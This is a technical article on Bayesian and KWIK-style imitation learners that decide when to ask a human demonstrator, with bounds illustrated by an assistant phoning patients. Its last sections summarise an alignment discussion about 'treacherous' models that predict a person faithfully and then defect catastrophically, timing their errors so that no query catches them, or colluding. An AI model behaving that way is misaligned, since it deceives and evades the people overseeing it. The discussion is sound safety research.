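A prior-averaged bound allows a learner to fail completely with some demonstrators if their total prior weight is small. A learner that only has to meet this bound may therefore need far fewer queries than a KWIK learner. But for a demonstrator with prior weight $w$, the bounded quantity can be $1/w$ times its average over the prior.

### Eight possible doctors

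Suppose a practice receives seven unusual kinds of message, once each and in a fixed order. For each message, the assistant has to decide whether to phone the patient (1) or not (0). The designer considers eight possible doctors. One never phones and has a prior weight of 0.93. Each of the other seven phones about exactly one kind of message, a different kind for each doctor, and has a prior weight of 0.01.

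A simple Bayesian rule is to act whenever the probability of an error is at most 0.02. When the first message arrives, only one of the eight doctors would phone, so not phoning is wrong with probability 0.01. The assistant therefore acts without asking and learns nothing. The same reasoning applies to every later message, so it never asks. Averaged over the prior, its chance of making an error is 7%, but it is certain to make one with any of the seven exceptional doctors.

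KWIK enumeration asks whenever the remaining models disagree. It asks the ordinary doctor seven times, asks an exceptional doctor until it reaches the message she would phone about, and never makes an error. A top-set imitator, which consults only the models whose share of the posterior passes the threshold α, can behave like either of them:

| Learner | Queries, ordinary doctor | Queries, exceptional doctor | Chance of an error, exceptional doctor | Average chance of an error |
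|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian that acts at an error probability of 0.02 or less | 0 | 0 | 100% | 7% |
| KWIK enumeration | 7 | 1 to 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-set imitator, α = 0.005 | 7 | 1 to 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-set imitator, α = 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 7% |

At α = 0.005 all eight models are in the top set, while at α = 0.02 only the ordinary doctor is.

Whether 7% is acceptable depends on what the prior weights represent. If they are frequencies, and a company installs the assistant in 1,000 practices, it will make an error for about 70 doctors. If there is only one doctor and the weights express the designer's uncertainty about her, the 7% describes the designer's knowledge, while the doctor's actual chance of an error is either 0 or 100%.

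The average number of errors also grows if the messages repeat, because the assistant never finds out about them. Over 1,000 messages spread evenly across the seven kinds, it makes about 143 errors with each exceptional doctor and none with the ordinary one, which averages to 10 over the prior.

### Half a mistake per bit

Bounds averaged over the prior are much better for ordinary Bayesian prediction, in which the learner sees the right answer after every guess. Haussler and colleagues studied it because practitioners complained that worst-case sample bounds were too pessimistic. They traced part of the problem to "minimax pessimism", the assumption that an adversary picks the hardest target in the class.

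Suppose the models that answer "yes" hold a fraction $p$ of the posterior weight. Since the target in their model comes from the prior, the right answer is "yes" with probability $p$. A learner that follows the weighted majority errs with probability $\min(p,1-p)$. One that draws a single model at random from the posterior and follows it (the Gibbs algorithm) errs with probability $2p(1-p)$, the chance that two independent draws disagree. The answer itself carries $H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits of information, and for every $p$,

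$$\min(p,1-p)\;\le\;2p(1-p)\;\le\;\tfrac12 H(p).$$

Each expected mistake therefore comes with at least two bits of information about which model is true. The total information can't exceed the entropy of the prior, so for any sequence of inputs fixed in advance,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{mistakes}]\;\le\;\tfrac12\sum_\pi w(\pi)\log_2\frac1{w(\pi)}.$$

The prior over the eight doctors has an entropy of 0.56 bits, which gives a bound of 0.28 mistakes on average. The majority learner averages 0.07, because it makes only one mistake with each exceptional doctor, and that mistake identifies her. For 1,024 equally likely prescription cutoffs, the bound is 5 mistakes, half the halving algorithm's worst-case bound.

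The theorem doesn't help the assistant that never asks. With feedback, the assistant makes an average of 0.07 mistakes however often the messages repeat, but without feedback the average reaches 10 after 1,000 messages. An act-or-query learner needs a rule that makes it ask often enough to get the information the theorem assumes it has.

### Query by committee

One such rule lets two randomly chosen models vote. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, analyze a learner that first trains on a stream of random messages and then works alone. During training it repeats these steps:

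1. It takes a new message, without the doctor's answer.
2. It draws two models at random from the posterior.
3. If they agree, it discards the message. If they disagree, it asks the doctor and deletes every model that was wrong.

Training ends after a run of agreements lasting $\frac1\varepsilon\ln\frac{\pi^2(n+1)^2}{3\delta}$ messages, where ε is the error tolerance, δ is the failure probability, $n$ is the number of queries so far, and π ≈ 3.14. With ε = 1%, δ = 5% and $n$ = 100, the run must last about 1,340 messages. After training, the learner answers each message with a model drawn at random from those that remain.

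The stopping rule works because the learner can infer how often it would be wrong from how often the two models disagree. If the doctor is drawn from the prior, then given her answers so far, she is one more random draw from the posterior. A model drawn from the posterior therefore disagrees with her, on average, exactly as often as it disagrees with another such draw.

In the example of the eight doctors, a random model's error on the first message is low on average but high for one doctor. Two random models disagree with probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2%. A random model's chance of being wrong about the doctor is also about 2% when averaged over the prior, but it is 1% for a doctor who wouldn't phone and 99% for the one who would. Agreement within the committee is therefore hardly any evidence about the doctor who would phone.

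How many queries the learner needs depends on how informative they are. Suppose the class has VC dimension $d$ and each query yields at least $g$ bits on average, whatever the learner has asked before. Freund and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of doctor, the messages and the learner's own random draws, the error is below ε after at most $m$ messages and $n$ queries, where

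$$n=\frac{10(d+1)}{g}\ln\frac{4m}{\delta}$$

and $m$ grows like $1/\varepsilon$, apart from logarithmic factors. Models in a class of VC dimension $d$ can produce only a limited number of answer patterns, so the answers to $m$ random messages contain only about $(d+1)\log_2(em/d)$ bits in total (here $e$ is the base of natural logarithms). If every query yields $g$ of those bits, the number of queries can grow only with $\log m$, and the gaps between queries have to get longer.

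In one geometric class, each model is a point in a ball, and the answer to each question is the side of a plane on which the point lies. If the prior and the inputs are uniform, $g$ is provably at least 0.672 bits in any number of dimensions. With $d=10$, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the theorem's upper limits are then about 83 million messages but only 3,700 queries. Cutting the error tolerance ε to 0.1% raises the query limit by about 400.

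When exceptions are rare, this result gives a large query bound, because the bound is inversely proportional to the information a question yields. A question about one of the seven kinds of message almost certainly gets the answer "no", so at first it yields only about 0.08 bits.

Asking the most informative question isn't always a good strategy. Freund and colleagues describe a problem that amounts to learning separate cutoffs for two drugs. A learner that invents its own questions could keep halving the range for the first drug, gaining a full bit of information each time, and learn nothing about the second. A committee avoids this because it only chooses among messages that arrive, and half of them are about the second drug.

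### From an average to one person

Suppose a theorem bounds the average of some nonnegative loss $L$, such as the number of errors or queries, by $B$. Every term in the average is nonnegative, so no single term can exceed the total:

$$w(\pi)L(\pi)\;\le\;\sum_{\pi'}w(\pi')L(\pi')\;\le\;B\quad\Longrightarrow\quad L(\pi)\le\frac{B}{w(\pi)}.$$

For an exceptional doctor, dividing the 7% average by her weight of 0.01 gives a bound of 7, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. But the conversion can't be improved in general. If the class contained only one exceptional doctor, with a weight of 0.01, the assistant that never asks would have an average error of 1%, and the conversion would give a bound of 100%, which is exactly its error for her. To guarantee an error of at most 1% for someone of weight 0.01, a designer who uses this conversion needs an average of at most 0.01%.

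The same argument works when demonstrators come from some other distribution $q$. If $q(\pi)\le\lambda w(\pi)$ for every π, then

$$\sum_\pi q(\pi)L(\pi)\;\le\;\lambda\sum_\pi w(\pi)L(\pi)\;\le\;\lambda B.$$

If each kind of exceptional doctor is three times as common in another town, at 3%, then λ is 3 and the bound guarantees that the assistant that never asks has an average error of at most 21%. Its average error is in fact exactly 21%. In the extreme case, $q$ puts all its weight on a single person and λ equals $1/w$.

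Query by committee needs relatively few extra queries when the prior is wrong in this way. According to Freund and colleagues, the number of messages grows by a factor of about $\lambda^2$, but the number of queries depends only on the logarithm of the number of messages. In the earlier example, $\lambda = 100$ raises the query bound from about 3,700 to 5,300, but the learner must look through nearly two trillion messages. The chance of an atypical training run is also an average over the prior, so it too can grow by a factor of $\lambda$.

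In the other direction, a bound $f(w)$ for each demonstrator gives an average of $\sum_\pi w(\pi)f(w(\pi))$. The result depends strongly on whether $f$ is logarithmic or reciprocal. The classic logarithmic bound is due to Ray Solomonoff, and Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2018), in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, give a modern version. Let ξ be the posterior-weighted average of the models' predictions. If the predictor sees every answer, the KL divergences between the true demonstrator's probabilities and those of ξ satisfy

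$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathrm{KL}_t\Big]\;\le\;\ln\frac1{w}.$$

The proof compares the probabilities that the true model and ξ give to the whole record of answers. Over any stretch of steps, the sum of the divergences is the expected logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. Since ξ is a weighted average that includes the true model with weight $w$, it gives every record at least $w$ times the true model's probability, so the ratio is at most $1/w$.

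For the eight doctors, the bound is 0.07 for the ordinary one and 4.6 for each exceptional one. Its average over the prior is 0.39, which is the prior's entropy in nats (0.56 bits). The average of $\ln(1/w)$ over the prior is always the entropy, which is finite for many infinite classes. If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the entropy is about 1.39 nats.

A bound proportional to $1/w$ behaves very differently. Each model contributes $w\times(1/w)=1$ to the average of $1/w$, so that average equals the number of models, which is 8 for the doctors and infinite for any infinite class, however fast the weights shrink. The query bound for the top-set imitator contains such a term, so its average is infinite for an infinite class. The imitator's actual share of queries still goes to zero on average, because it goes to zero for each demonstrator and never exceeds 100%, so demonstrators with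 tiny weights contribute almost nothing to the average.

Lattimore and colleagues use both conversions in a single proof. They measure uncertainty by the information the predictor expects to gain from the next answer, which it can calculate without knowing the truth. If the demonstrator is drawn from the prior, these expected gains sum to at most the prior's entropy on average. Dividing by $w$ then gives a bound for one particular demonstrator. With 1,000 equally weighted models, this bound is about 6,900.

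For a finite class with equal weights, a more careful proof reduces the bound to about 390. A lower bound shows that the total can exceed 22 for some demonstrators, although the average over the prior is at most 6.9. Dividing by $w$ is always valid, but it can be far too pessimistic when we know more about the learner than its average.

### A Bayesian learner with a KWIK guarantee

A Bayesian learner can also get a worst-case guarantee directly, if it bases its decision to ask on the most discrepant plausible model instead of the average error. Lattimore and colleagues show how to do this, and they match the best known KWIK bounds. With $K$ equally weighted models and yes-or-no answers that may vary, the method works like this:

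1. The learner keeps every model whose posterior weight has never fallen below $\delta/K$.
2. For each new input, it finds the kept model whose predicted probabilities are furthest from the posterior average ξ. The measure is the squared Hellinger distance, $\sum_a(\sqrt{\nu(a)}-\sqrt{\xi(a)})^2$, where ν is the model and $a$ runs over the possible answers.
3. If that distance is at most $\varepsilon^2$, it predicts with ξ. Otherwise it asks.

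The true model stays on the list throughout with probability at least $1-\delta$. When it does, every prediction is within ε of the true probability. Again with probability at least $1-\delta$, the distances in step 2 add up to at most $10K\ln(K/\delta)$ over all the queries. Each query contributes more than $\varepsilon^2$ to that sum, so their number is at most

$$\frac{10K}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac K\delta .$$

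This bound has the same form as the one in *The Adaptive k-Meteorologists Problem*. With 1,000 models, an accuracy of 0.1 and δ = 1%, it comes to about 11.5 million queries, including constants. The learner computes an ordinary posterior, but its guarantee holds for every demonstrator in the class. For this guarantee, the bound on queries has a factor of $K$, where the entropy bound had only $\log K$.

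If the prior weights are unequal, the calculation requires the true demonstrator's weight, just as choosing α does for the top-set imitator.

### The least favorable prior

There is one setting in which the best possible worst case equals an average. Suppose the class is finite, the run is finite with finitely many possible inputs and answers, and a single number measures everything that can go wrong, for example the number of queries plus $M$ times the number of errors. Write $C(A,\pi)$ for the expected cost of learner $A$ with demonstrator π. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 then implies that

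$$\min_A\max_\pi C(A,\pi)\;=\;\max_w\min_A\sum_\pi w(\pi)\,C(A,\pi),$$

where the learner may make random choices. On the left, an adversary picks the demonstrator after seeing the learner's strategy. On the right, the adversary has to announce a prior first, and the learner does as well as it can against that prior. The prior that makes this hardest is called the least favorable one.

Going from a worst-case bound to a Bayesian one is easy, because an average never exceeds a maximum. Haussler and colleagues use this to bound the error of the Bayesian majority rule. For any class of VC dimension $d$, a known algorithm has at most a $d/m$ chance of a mistake on the $m$th random example, whatever the target is. Under every prior, the majority rule has the lowest possible average chance of a mistake, so its average is also at most $d/m$.

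The example of the eight doctors illustrates the harder direction. Suppose an error is as bad as 100 queries. Under the designer's prior, never asking gives an average loss equivalent to 100 × 0.07 = 7 queries, and asking whenever the models disagree gives 6.79. No policy in between has a lower average loss, so no learner can have a worst-case loss below 6.79.

A learner that randomizes can almost reach that figure. It asks like the enumeration algorithm but skips the first query with a probability of 5.5%, skips later ones with smaller probabilities, and never skips the seventh. With the right probabilities, its expected cost is 6.80 with each of the eight doctors. The designer's prior is therefore very nearly the least favorable one. Under this prior, exceptions are just common enough to be worth asking about, even though the answer nearly always reveals no exception.

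This is no longer true if an error is only as bad as ten queries. Never asking then has an average loss of 0.7, the lowest possible under the designer's prior, but a loss of 10 with an exceptional doctor. Asking every time has a loss of at most 7 with any doctor. A learner that is optimal on average can therefore have a higher worst-case loss than one that ignores the prior. The adversary would choose a prior with more weight on the exceptional doctors.

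Despite the equality, worst-case and Bayesian guarantees are not interchangeable. The least favorable prior depends on $M$ and doesn't represent anyone's beliefs about real doctors. A theorem with separate bounds for errors and queries may also have a different worst prior for each. The assistant that never asks makes the most errors when the prior puts all its weight on exceptional doctors, while enumeration asks most often when all the weight is on the ordinary one. With infinitely many models, a least favorable prior may not exist.

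### Wrong priors that leave nobody out

A designer's prior is never exactly right. If it gives some weight to every possible demonstrator, the question is how quickly performance worsens as the weights become less accurate.

Haussler and colleagues show that, for a majority learner with full feedback, if the target comes from a distribution $Q$ and the learner uses a prior $P$, the expected number of mistakes is at most the entropy of $Q$ plus the KL divergence of $Q$ from $P$, both in bits. If the target is always one exceptional doctor with prior weight 1/100, the first term is zero and the second is $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6. The bound grows only logarithmically as her prior weight shrinks. When the inputs are random, Haussler and colleagues also prove bounds that don't depend on the prior's weights, as long as the prior doesn't rule out any possible set of answers.

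Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, study a learner that chooses actions for reward. Their main example is Thompson sampling, which draws a model from the posterior at each step and takes the action that is best according to that model. Let ε be the total variation distance between the true prior and the one the learner uses, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If average rewards lie between 0 and 1, using the wrong prior for $T$ steps changes the expected total reward by at most

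$$2T^2\varepsilon.$$

On each step, the wrong prior changes the learner's choice with probability at most $2\varepsilon$ on average, so it changes the whole run with probability at most $2T\varepsilon$. A changed run can lose at most $T$, so the expected loss from the wrong prior is at most $2T^2\varepsilon$. Simchowitz and colleagues also construct priors for which the loss is about $T^2\varepsilon/2$, so the $T^2$ is unavoidable in general.

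With ε = 0.001, the loss over 10 steps is at most 0.2 out of a possible 10. At 500 steps the bound is 500, the maximum possible loss, so it is useless. Simchowitz and colleagues note that a different argument, known as the "grain of truth", applies to very long runs. As long as the true environment has some prior weight, a Bayesian learner should eventually find the best policy.

That argument depends on feedback. The designer's prior gives each of the eight doctors positive probability, but the assistant that never asks gets no feedback, so it will treat an exceptional doctor's patients wrongly forever.

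The $T^2$ bound also requires the learner's behavior to change smoothly with its posterior. Thompson sampling satisfies this condition, but rules with thresholds may not. For example, the top-set imitator with α = 0.01 asks up to seven times and makes no errors if each exceptional doctor has a prior weight of 0.011. If each weight is 0.009, it never asks and always gets the exceptional doctors wrong, even though the total variation distance between the two priors is only 0.014.

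*Robustness of Bayesian Pool-based Active Learning Against Prior Misspecification* (Cuong, Ye and Lee, 2016) proves a similar result for a learner that picks its questions from a fixed pool. It measures the value of a question by how many models the question rules out, counting only models whose weight exceeds a threshold. Its example has two questions and four models. Under the true prior, only two of the models have any weight, and only the first question distinguishes between them. If the learner's prior gives the other two models a tiny positive weight, both questions appear equally valuable. However small the error in the prior, an optimal learner may then pick the second question, which is worthless.

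When the value of a question changes smoothly with the prior, the loss from using a wrong prior is at most proportional to the error in that prior. Cuong and colleagues also show that if identifying the true model never takes more than $K$ questions, a learner that is optimal for the wrong prior needs at most $2K\|p_1-p_0\|$ more questions on average than one that is optimal for the right prior. Here $\|p_1-p_0\|$ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two priors' weights.

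This theorem excludes the worst-case number of questions because a tiny change in the prior can change that number sharply. A designer who is certain that the doctor is the ordinary one needs no questions to identify her, but a designer who gives each exceptional doctor even a one-in-a-billion chance needs seven in the worst case.

A designer who can't decide between several priors can mix them. If the true prior is one of $k$ candidates and the learner uses their equal mixture, the true prior gives no model more than $k$ times the weight the mixture gives it. This is the earlier condition with λ = $k$, so the average cost is at most $k$ times what the designer expected. In Cuong and colleagues' experiments, a mixture of four priors did better than this bound suggests. They scored each prior by the area under the accuracy curve over the first 150 labeled examples. On seven newsgroup classification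 tasks, the mixture averaged 82.7, compared with 83.4 for the best single prior and 73.5 for the worst.

Another option is to estimate the prior from earlier cases. Simchowitz and colleagues analyze a learner that spends its first episodes exploring, fits a prior to the results, and uses it from then on. In a simulation with six actions and ten steps per episode, the learner performed nearly as well after 5,000 exploratory episodes as one that knew the true prior. They assume that the prior belongs to a known family, such as normal distributions, so the learner only has to estimate a few parameters.

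For a list of distinct types of doctor, there may be no such family, and estimating the weights by simple counting is risky. If a type makes up 1% of doctors, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 100 doctors includes none of that type, and counting would then give it a weight of zero. Even a small positive weight leaves a doctor of that type badly protected. Lowering one exceptional doctor's weight from 0.01 to 0.000001 moves the prior by a total variation distance of only about 0.01, which is a minor error in every theorem stated in terms of that distance. But for that doctor, the factor $1/w$ rises from a hundred to a million.

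## Must the number of queries grow with the number of plausible humans?

In the worst case, the number of queries must grow with the number of plausible humans. If each wrong model of the doctor errs on a message that nearly all the others get right, a learner that takes no risks has to rule out the models one at a time. It needs far fewer queries if large groups of models disagree with each other. For $N$ different models with fixed yes-or-no answers, the worst-case number of queries lies between $\log_2 N$ and $N-1$. The lower bound holds because an adversary can make every answer favor the larger group, so each query rules out at most half of the remaining models. The upper bound holds because KWIK enumeration never needs more than $N-1$ queries. For a million models, the range is 20 to 999,999.

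### How a Bayesian learner estimates its own error

The Bayesian KWIK learner of Lattimore and colleagues, which asks whenever a plausible model is too far from its averaged prediction ξ, has a query bound near the top of this range. The learner can't compute its real error without knowing the true model, so it uses an upper estimate:

$$\hat h_t=\max_{\nu\in\mathcal M_t}\frac{w(\nu)}{w}\,h_t(\nu,\xi).$$

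Here $\mathcal M_t$ is the set of models still plausible, $h_t$ is the squared Hellinger distance, and $w$ is the prior weight of the true demonstrator. With equal weights the fraction is 1, so the estimate is the distance from ξ to the furthest plausible model.

With $K$ equally weighted models and a tolerance of ε for this estimate, the learner makes $O\!\left(\frac K\varepsilon\ln\frac K\delta\right)$ queries. Setting the tolerance to $\varepsilon^2$, to get within ε of the true probabilities, gives the same $K/\varepsilon^2$ factor as the k-meteorologists algorithm.

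The two bounds match because both learners have to refute each wrong model separately, through noisy answers. In the Bayesian version, a wrong model loses weight whenever it differs from the truth on a queried step. Before it stops being plausible, its squared distances from the truth add up to at most $\ln(K/\delta)$ on average. For 1,000 models and δ = 1%, that is about 11.5 per model. The proof bounds the largest distance at each step by the sum over all plausible models, which gives a total of order $K\ln(K/\delta)$.

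Replacing the largest distance with the sum overstates the distance only slightly if one model is far from the rest at each step, but by a factor of hundreds if half of the models are far away. Lattimore and colleagues point out that the dependence on $K$ is a worst case, which arises only when a single model differs from ξ at each step. In their simple example, model $k$ predicts $k$ ones followed by zeros forever, like a doctor who approves a patient's first $k$ renewals and then refuses all the rest. As long as the ones continue, each step rules out exactly one model.

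They also tested the estimate on an easier problem. The class contained 41 models of a coin, with probabilities of heads from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/40, and the true coin was fair. Over 20,000 sequences of 100 tosses, the average estimate stayed close to a standard confidence bound for a coin's bias. The theorem's limit on the sum of the estimates, about 2,500, is uninformative here, because a squared Hellinger distance is at most 2 and 100 of them can sum to at most 200. Each toss is evidence about nearly all the wrong models at once, which shrinks the estimate, but the limit doesn't account for this.

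In the original setup, the learner sees the next symbol whether or not it has made a prediction. The proof still works if the learner updates only on queries, as an assistant would, because only the distances on queried steps count toward the total. The Bayesian version also takes less computation, about $K$ operations per step, whereas a simple implementation of the k-meteorologists algorithm takes about $K^2$ because it compares every pair of models.

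### One dissenter per decision

In 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave an example showing that no learner can avoid the factor $K$ if it accepts no risk. The example appears in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen's post about the top-set imitator.

There are $N$ models of a person, one of them correct, and $N$ decisions, each of which could end in catastrophe. On each decision, one model disagrees with all the rest, and it is a different model each time. The model that disagrees is wrong on every decision except one, where it is the correct model and all the others recommend the same catastrophic action. The learner doesn't know in advance which decision that is.

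Every decision looks the same to the learner, with 999 models predicting one thing and one predicting another. It can't safely follow either side, because the majority will be disastrously wrong once and the dissenting model is usually wrong. Christiano concluded that the learner has to ask every time, so the number of queries grows as $1/w$, where $w=1/N$ is the prior weight of the correct model.

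Cohen pointed out that the decisions aren't quite symmetrical, because each answer rules out some models. If the first answer rules out the one model of 1,000 that differs from the rest, 999 remain, then 998, and so on. When the correct model is the one that differs, the answer rules out all the others and the queries stop. The learner therefore makes at most 999 queries, and about 500 on average if the correct model is equally likely to come at any point in the sequence. Cohen agreed that Christiano's conclusion still holds.

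The example has the same structure as the class from KWIK theory in which the doctor phones about exactly one kind of message. Averaging over the prior doesn't help here because the 1,000 models are equally likely, whereas the ordinary doctor held 93% of the weight among the eight doctors. Each time the learner skips a query and follows the majority, it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of skipping the decision that matters. To keep its total risk at 1%, it can skip only ten of the thousand decisions.

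Cohen added that his proven bound was worse than $1/w$. Suppose α is just below 1/1000, so that every surviving model is in the top set. The imitator then behaves exactly like KWIK enumeration and makes at most 999 queries, while the bound in Theorem 1 is about $5\times10^{13}$. A better proof could lower that bound, but not below 999.

### Why ordinary prediction needs only a logarithm

Ordinary Bayesian predictors also face cases where one model disagrees with all the others, yet their total error grows only as $\ln(1/w)$. *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) explains the difference using learners that guess at every step and always see the right answer afterwards. One learner keeps a numbered list of models and follows the first that fits the data so far. Each mistake eliminates only the model the learner was following, so if the true model is number $m$, the learner can make $m-1$ mistakes.

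A learner that takes a weighted vote does much better. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the surviving weight, just as each mistake by the halving algorithm eliminates at least half of the surviving models. If the weights initially sum to at most one and the true model has weight $w$, the learner makes at most $\log_2(1/w)$ mistakes. *Universal Learning Theory* suggests giving model $i$ the weight $(i+1)^{-2}$. If the true model is millionth on the list, the vote then makes at most 39 mistakes, compared with up to 999,999 for the learner that follows the list.

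Christiano's example with 1,000 models separates these learners sharply:

| Learner | Most mistakes | Most queries |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the weighted vote, sees every answer | 1 | 0 |
| Follows the first surviving model, sees every answer | 999 | 0 |
| Asks whenever the surviving models disagree | 0 | 999 |

The vote's single mistake is the catastrophe. It gets every other decision right without asking, because it ignores the dissenter.

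The logarithmic bound therefore depends on counting only the rounds in which the majority vote is wrong, each of which eliminates many models. When the vote is right and a small minority is wrong, the learner gains almost no information, but the round doesn't count toward the bound. A learner that can't risk being wrong has to query before it knows which will happen, so the query counts either way. In the example, its first query has a 99.9% chance of eliminating just one model. The answer provides about 0.011 bits on average, and the learner needs ten bits to identify the correct model.

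The usual remedy, allowing a few mistakes, is unacceptable in Christiano's example, because the first mistake is the one the learner exists to prevent.

### Asking only when harmful models could decide the vote

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, replied with an algorithm that tolerates ordinary mistakes but not catastrophic ones. It assumes that the person always gives the same answer in the same situation, that there are two possible answers, and that the designer knows two numbers:

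- $m$, an upper limit on the total prior weight of the harmful models, whose advice could lead to catastrophe
- $w_{\min}$, a lower limit on the prior weight of the true model

Kosoy calls these ε and δ, which stand for accuracy and failure probability in KWIK theory. The learner first discards every model with a weight below $w_{\min}$. For each decision, let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the total prior weights of the surviving models that output 0 and 1, respectively.

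1. If $p_0>p_1+m$, or if no surviving model answers 1, the learner answers 0.
2. If $p_1>p_0+m$, or if no surviving model answers 0, it answers 1.
3. Otherwise it asks the person and deletes every model that was wrong.

Suppose $m$ is 0.05 and the vote is 0.60 to 0.40. The learner acts without asking, because even if harmful models supplied 0.05 of the larger side, the rest of that side would still win 0.55 to 0.40. If the vote is 0.52 to 0.48, harmful models could have decided it, so the learner asks. KWIK enumeration would ask in both cases.

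Kosoy's rule resembles the compromise of Sayedi and colleagues. Balsubramani explains that the margin of the vote in that compromise measures the learner's confidence. The threshold there depends on how many mistakes the learner may still make, while Kosoy's depends on how much of the vote could be harmful.

To bound the number of queries, let $P=p_0+p_1$ be the total surviving weight. The learner asks only if the two sides differ by at most $m$, so the larger side weighs at most $(P+m)/2$. Whatever the answer, the new total $P'$ satisfies

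$$P'-m\;\le\;\tfrac12\,(P-m).$$

Each query at least halves the amount by which the surviving weight exceeds $m$. Since the total starts at no more than 1, it falls to $2m$ or less after about $\log_2(1/m)$ queries. Every surviving model weighs at least $w_{\min}$, so at most $2m/w_{\min}$ models are left, and each further query deletes at least one of them. The total is at most about

$$\log_2\frac1m+\frac{2m}{w_{\min}},$$

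which is Kosoy's $O(\log\frac1\varepsilon+\frac\varepsilon\delta)$ with the constants filled in.

If the true model has a prior weight of at least $2^{-30}$, about one in a billion, the bound works out as follows:

| Total weight of harmful models, at most | Ratio $m/w_{\min}$ | Queries, at most |
|---|---|---|
| $2^{-10}$ (about one in a thousand) | about 1 million | about 2.1 million |
| $2^{-20}$ (about one in a million) | 1,024 | 2,068 |
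| $2^{-30}$ (about one in a billion) | 1 | 32 |

Enumeration could need about a billion queries in every row. The true model's absolute weight matters far less here than its weight relative to the harmful models. In Christiano's example, the harmful models hold nearly all the weight, so the algorithm has to query the human as often as before.

The assistant needs fewer queries because it accepts ordinary mistakes. In the 0.60 to 0.40 vote, the doctor's true model may be in the minority, and an assistant that learns only from queries won't find out. To handle this, Kosoy assumes that any predictor built only from non-harmful models is safe, and says that this assumption needs a formal justification.

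Earlier in the discussion, Kosoy had called a closely related assumption cheating, because harmless models can be dangerous in combination. Two doctors might each treat a condition safely, but with different drugs that are dangerous together. An assistant that followed a model of one doctor on Monday and of the other on Tuesday could poison the patient. Kosoy suggested assuming instead that any dangerous strategy takes many extra bits to describe, even given a description of the demonstrator.

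Kosoy's algorithm also assumes that asking is never dangerous. Christiano questioned this because many systems might stop and wait for humans at the same time.

Christiano accepted that the algorithm settles the question for people who always answer the same way. For people whose answers vary, he expected the number of queries to grow with the square of the ratio, because a harmful model could shift probabilities slightly instead of giving a plainly wrong answer. A ratio of 1,024 would then mean about a million queries. Cohen was less sure that the algorithm would be easy to extend to people whose answers vary. Query probabilities can shrink to zero and still add up to infinitely many queries, which can't happen if every probability is either 0 or 1.

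### How large is the ratio?

Nobody in the discussion could measure the ratio of harmful weight to true weight. Christiano thought it might well be $2^{100}$ or more. If the learner needed that many answers, collecting them at one per second would take about $4\times10^{22}$ years.

Christiano worried about harmful models that simulate a planner with its own goals. Such a model, called "treacherous" in the discussion, predicts the person correctly for as long as this preserves the planner's influence, then gives one catastrophic answer when the planner expects to succeed. He argued that if a realistic model of a person takes a trillion bits to describe, an honest model could easily need 100 bits more than a treacherous one. That is a difference of one part in ten billion, but under a prior based on program length it makes the honest model $2^{100}$ times less probable.

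Cohen answered that even if a treacherous model has a billion times the weight of the true model, a single query exposes it when their predictions differ. A large ratio therefore leads to many queries only if there are many treacherous models. Christiano replied that there would be many, because anyone can pad a program with useless bits. If one treacherous model is 100 bits shorter than the true model, about $2^{100}$ padded copies of it are at least as short as the true model.

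Cohen's main argument was that most of the wrong models are ruled out early. A model with more prior weight than the true one is usually simple, and simple models tend to be wrong about almost everything. If the imitator first observes a particular paragraph of text, at least half of those models would have predicted something else. As long as this continues, each answer roughly doubles the weight of the true model, and the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of $1/w$. Progress slows once the remaining rivals can all predict the person well and err only on purpose.

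Christiano accepted the early phase but said it left the hard part unproved. Competent treacherous models would remain after that phase because they rarely make mistakes, so a theorem about safety would have to cover what happens afterward.

The number of queries in the later phase depends on whether those models err at different times. In Christiano's example they do, which requires the most answers from the person. Cohen doubted that this would happen, because an error gives a model far more influence at some moments than at others. Many models should therefore err at the same moments, and a single answer would then eliminate all of them. Spreading the errors out would exhaust the person's patience and help the models that had not yet erred, but it would not benefit the models that erred first.

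Christiano objected that if so many treacherous models are about to err that a query is almost certain, each would do better to wait until a query is less likely. Suppose the person will answer a billion queries and there are two billion treacherous models. Among the two billion best opportunities to err, there must be some where the chance of a query is at most one half, and a competent model would find one.

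Cohen replied that the imitator asks whenever a model in the top set dissents, rather than planning its queries in advance. If α is low enough to keep the true model in the set, no other model there can depart from it without triggering a query. That answers the worry about safety but not the one about the number of queries, since two billion models that dissent at different times can still trigger two billion queries. Another participant suggested that the models might help each other because any of them would prefer a takeover by another to none at all. Cohen thought few would, since another model's takeover would probably be almost worthless to a model with different goals.

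Cohen also guessed that honest models are shorter than treacherous ones. A treacherous model must compute both the correct answer and when to depart from it, so removing the second computation should leave a shorter program. Christiano disagreed, because a short program can generate a longer one and run it. The part that predicts the person may therefore take more bits to write out on its own than the whole program that generates it.

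Kosoy hoped to keep the ratio small by choosing a better prior. A complete hypothesis must describe both a world and the "bridge rules", which specify where in that world the learner's data come from. A treacherous hypothesis may describe beings who deliberately simulate the learner's situation. Their interest in that situation explains why the data come from it, so the hypothesis needs shorter bridge rules and gains weight. Kosoy had first argued that a large ratio would mean we probably live in such a simulation, but withdrew the claim after Christiano's objections.

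The proposed prior draws the description of the world from an ordinary simplicity prior. It then passes the output through a randomly wired machine with a large random number of internal states, which serves as the bridge rules. The prior doesn't penalize any hypothesis for this added complexity, so shorter bridge rules no longer give a hypothesis an advantage.

Christiano had considered something similar and found a loophole. A hypothesis could describe a giant world that runs every possible program, and use the free machine to pick out a particular one. Kosoy replied that a random machine is very unlikely to do this. To pick out a program of $n$ bits, a machine with $M$ states needs about $n$ of them wired in a particular way, which has probability roughly $M^{-n}$. For 100 bits and 1,000 states, that is $10^{-300}$, whereas writing the program directly into the hypothesis multiplies the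 hypothesis's probability by about $10^{-30}$.

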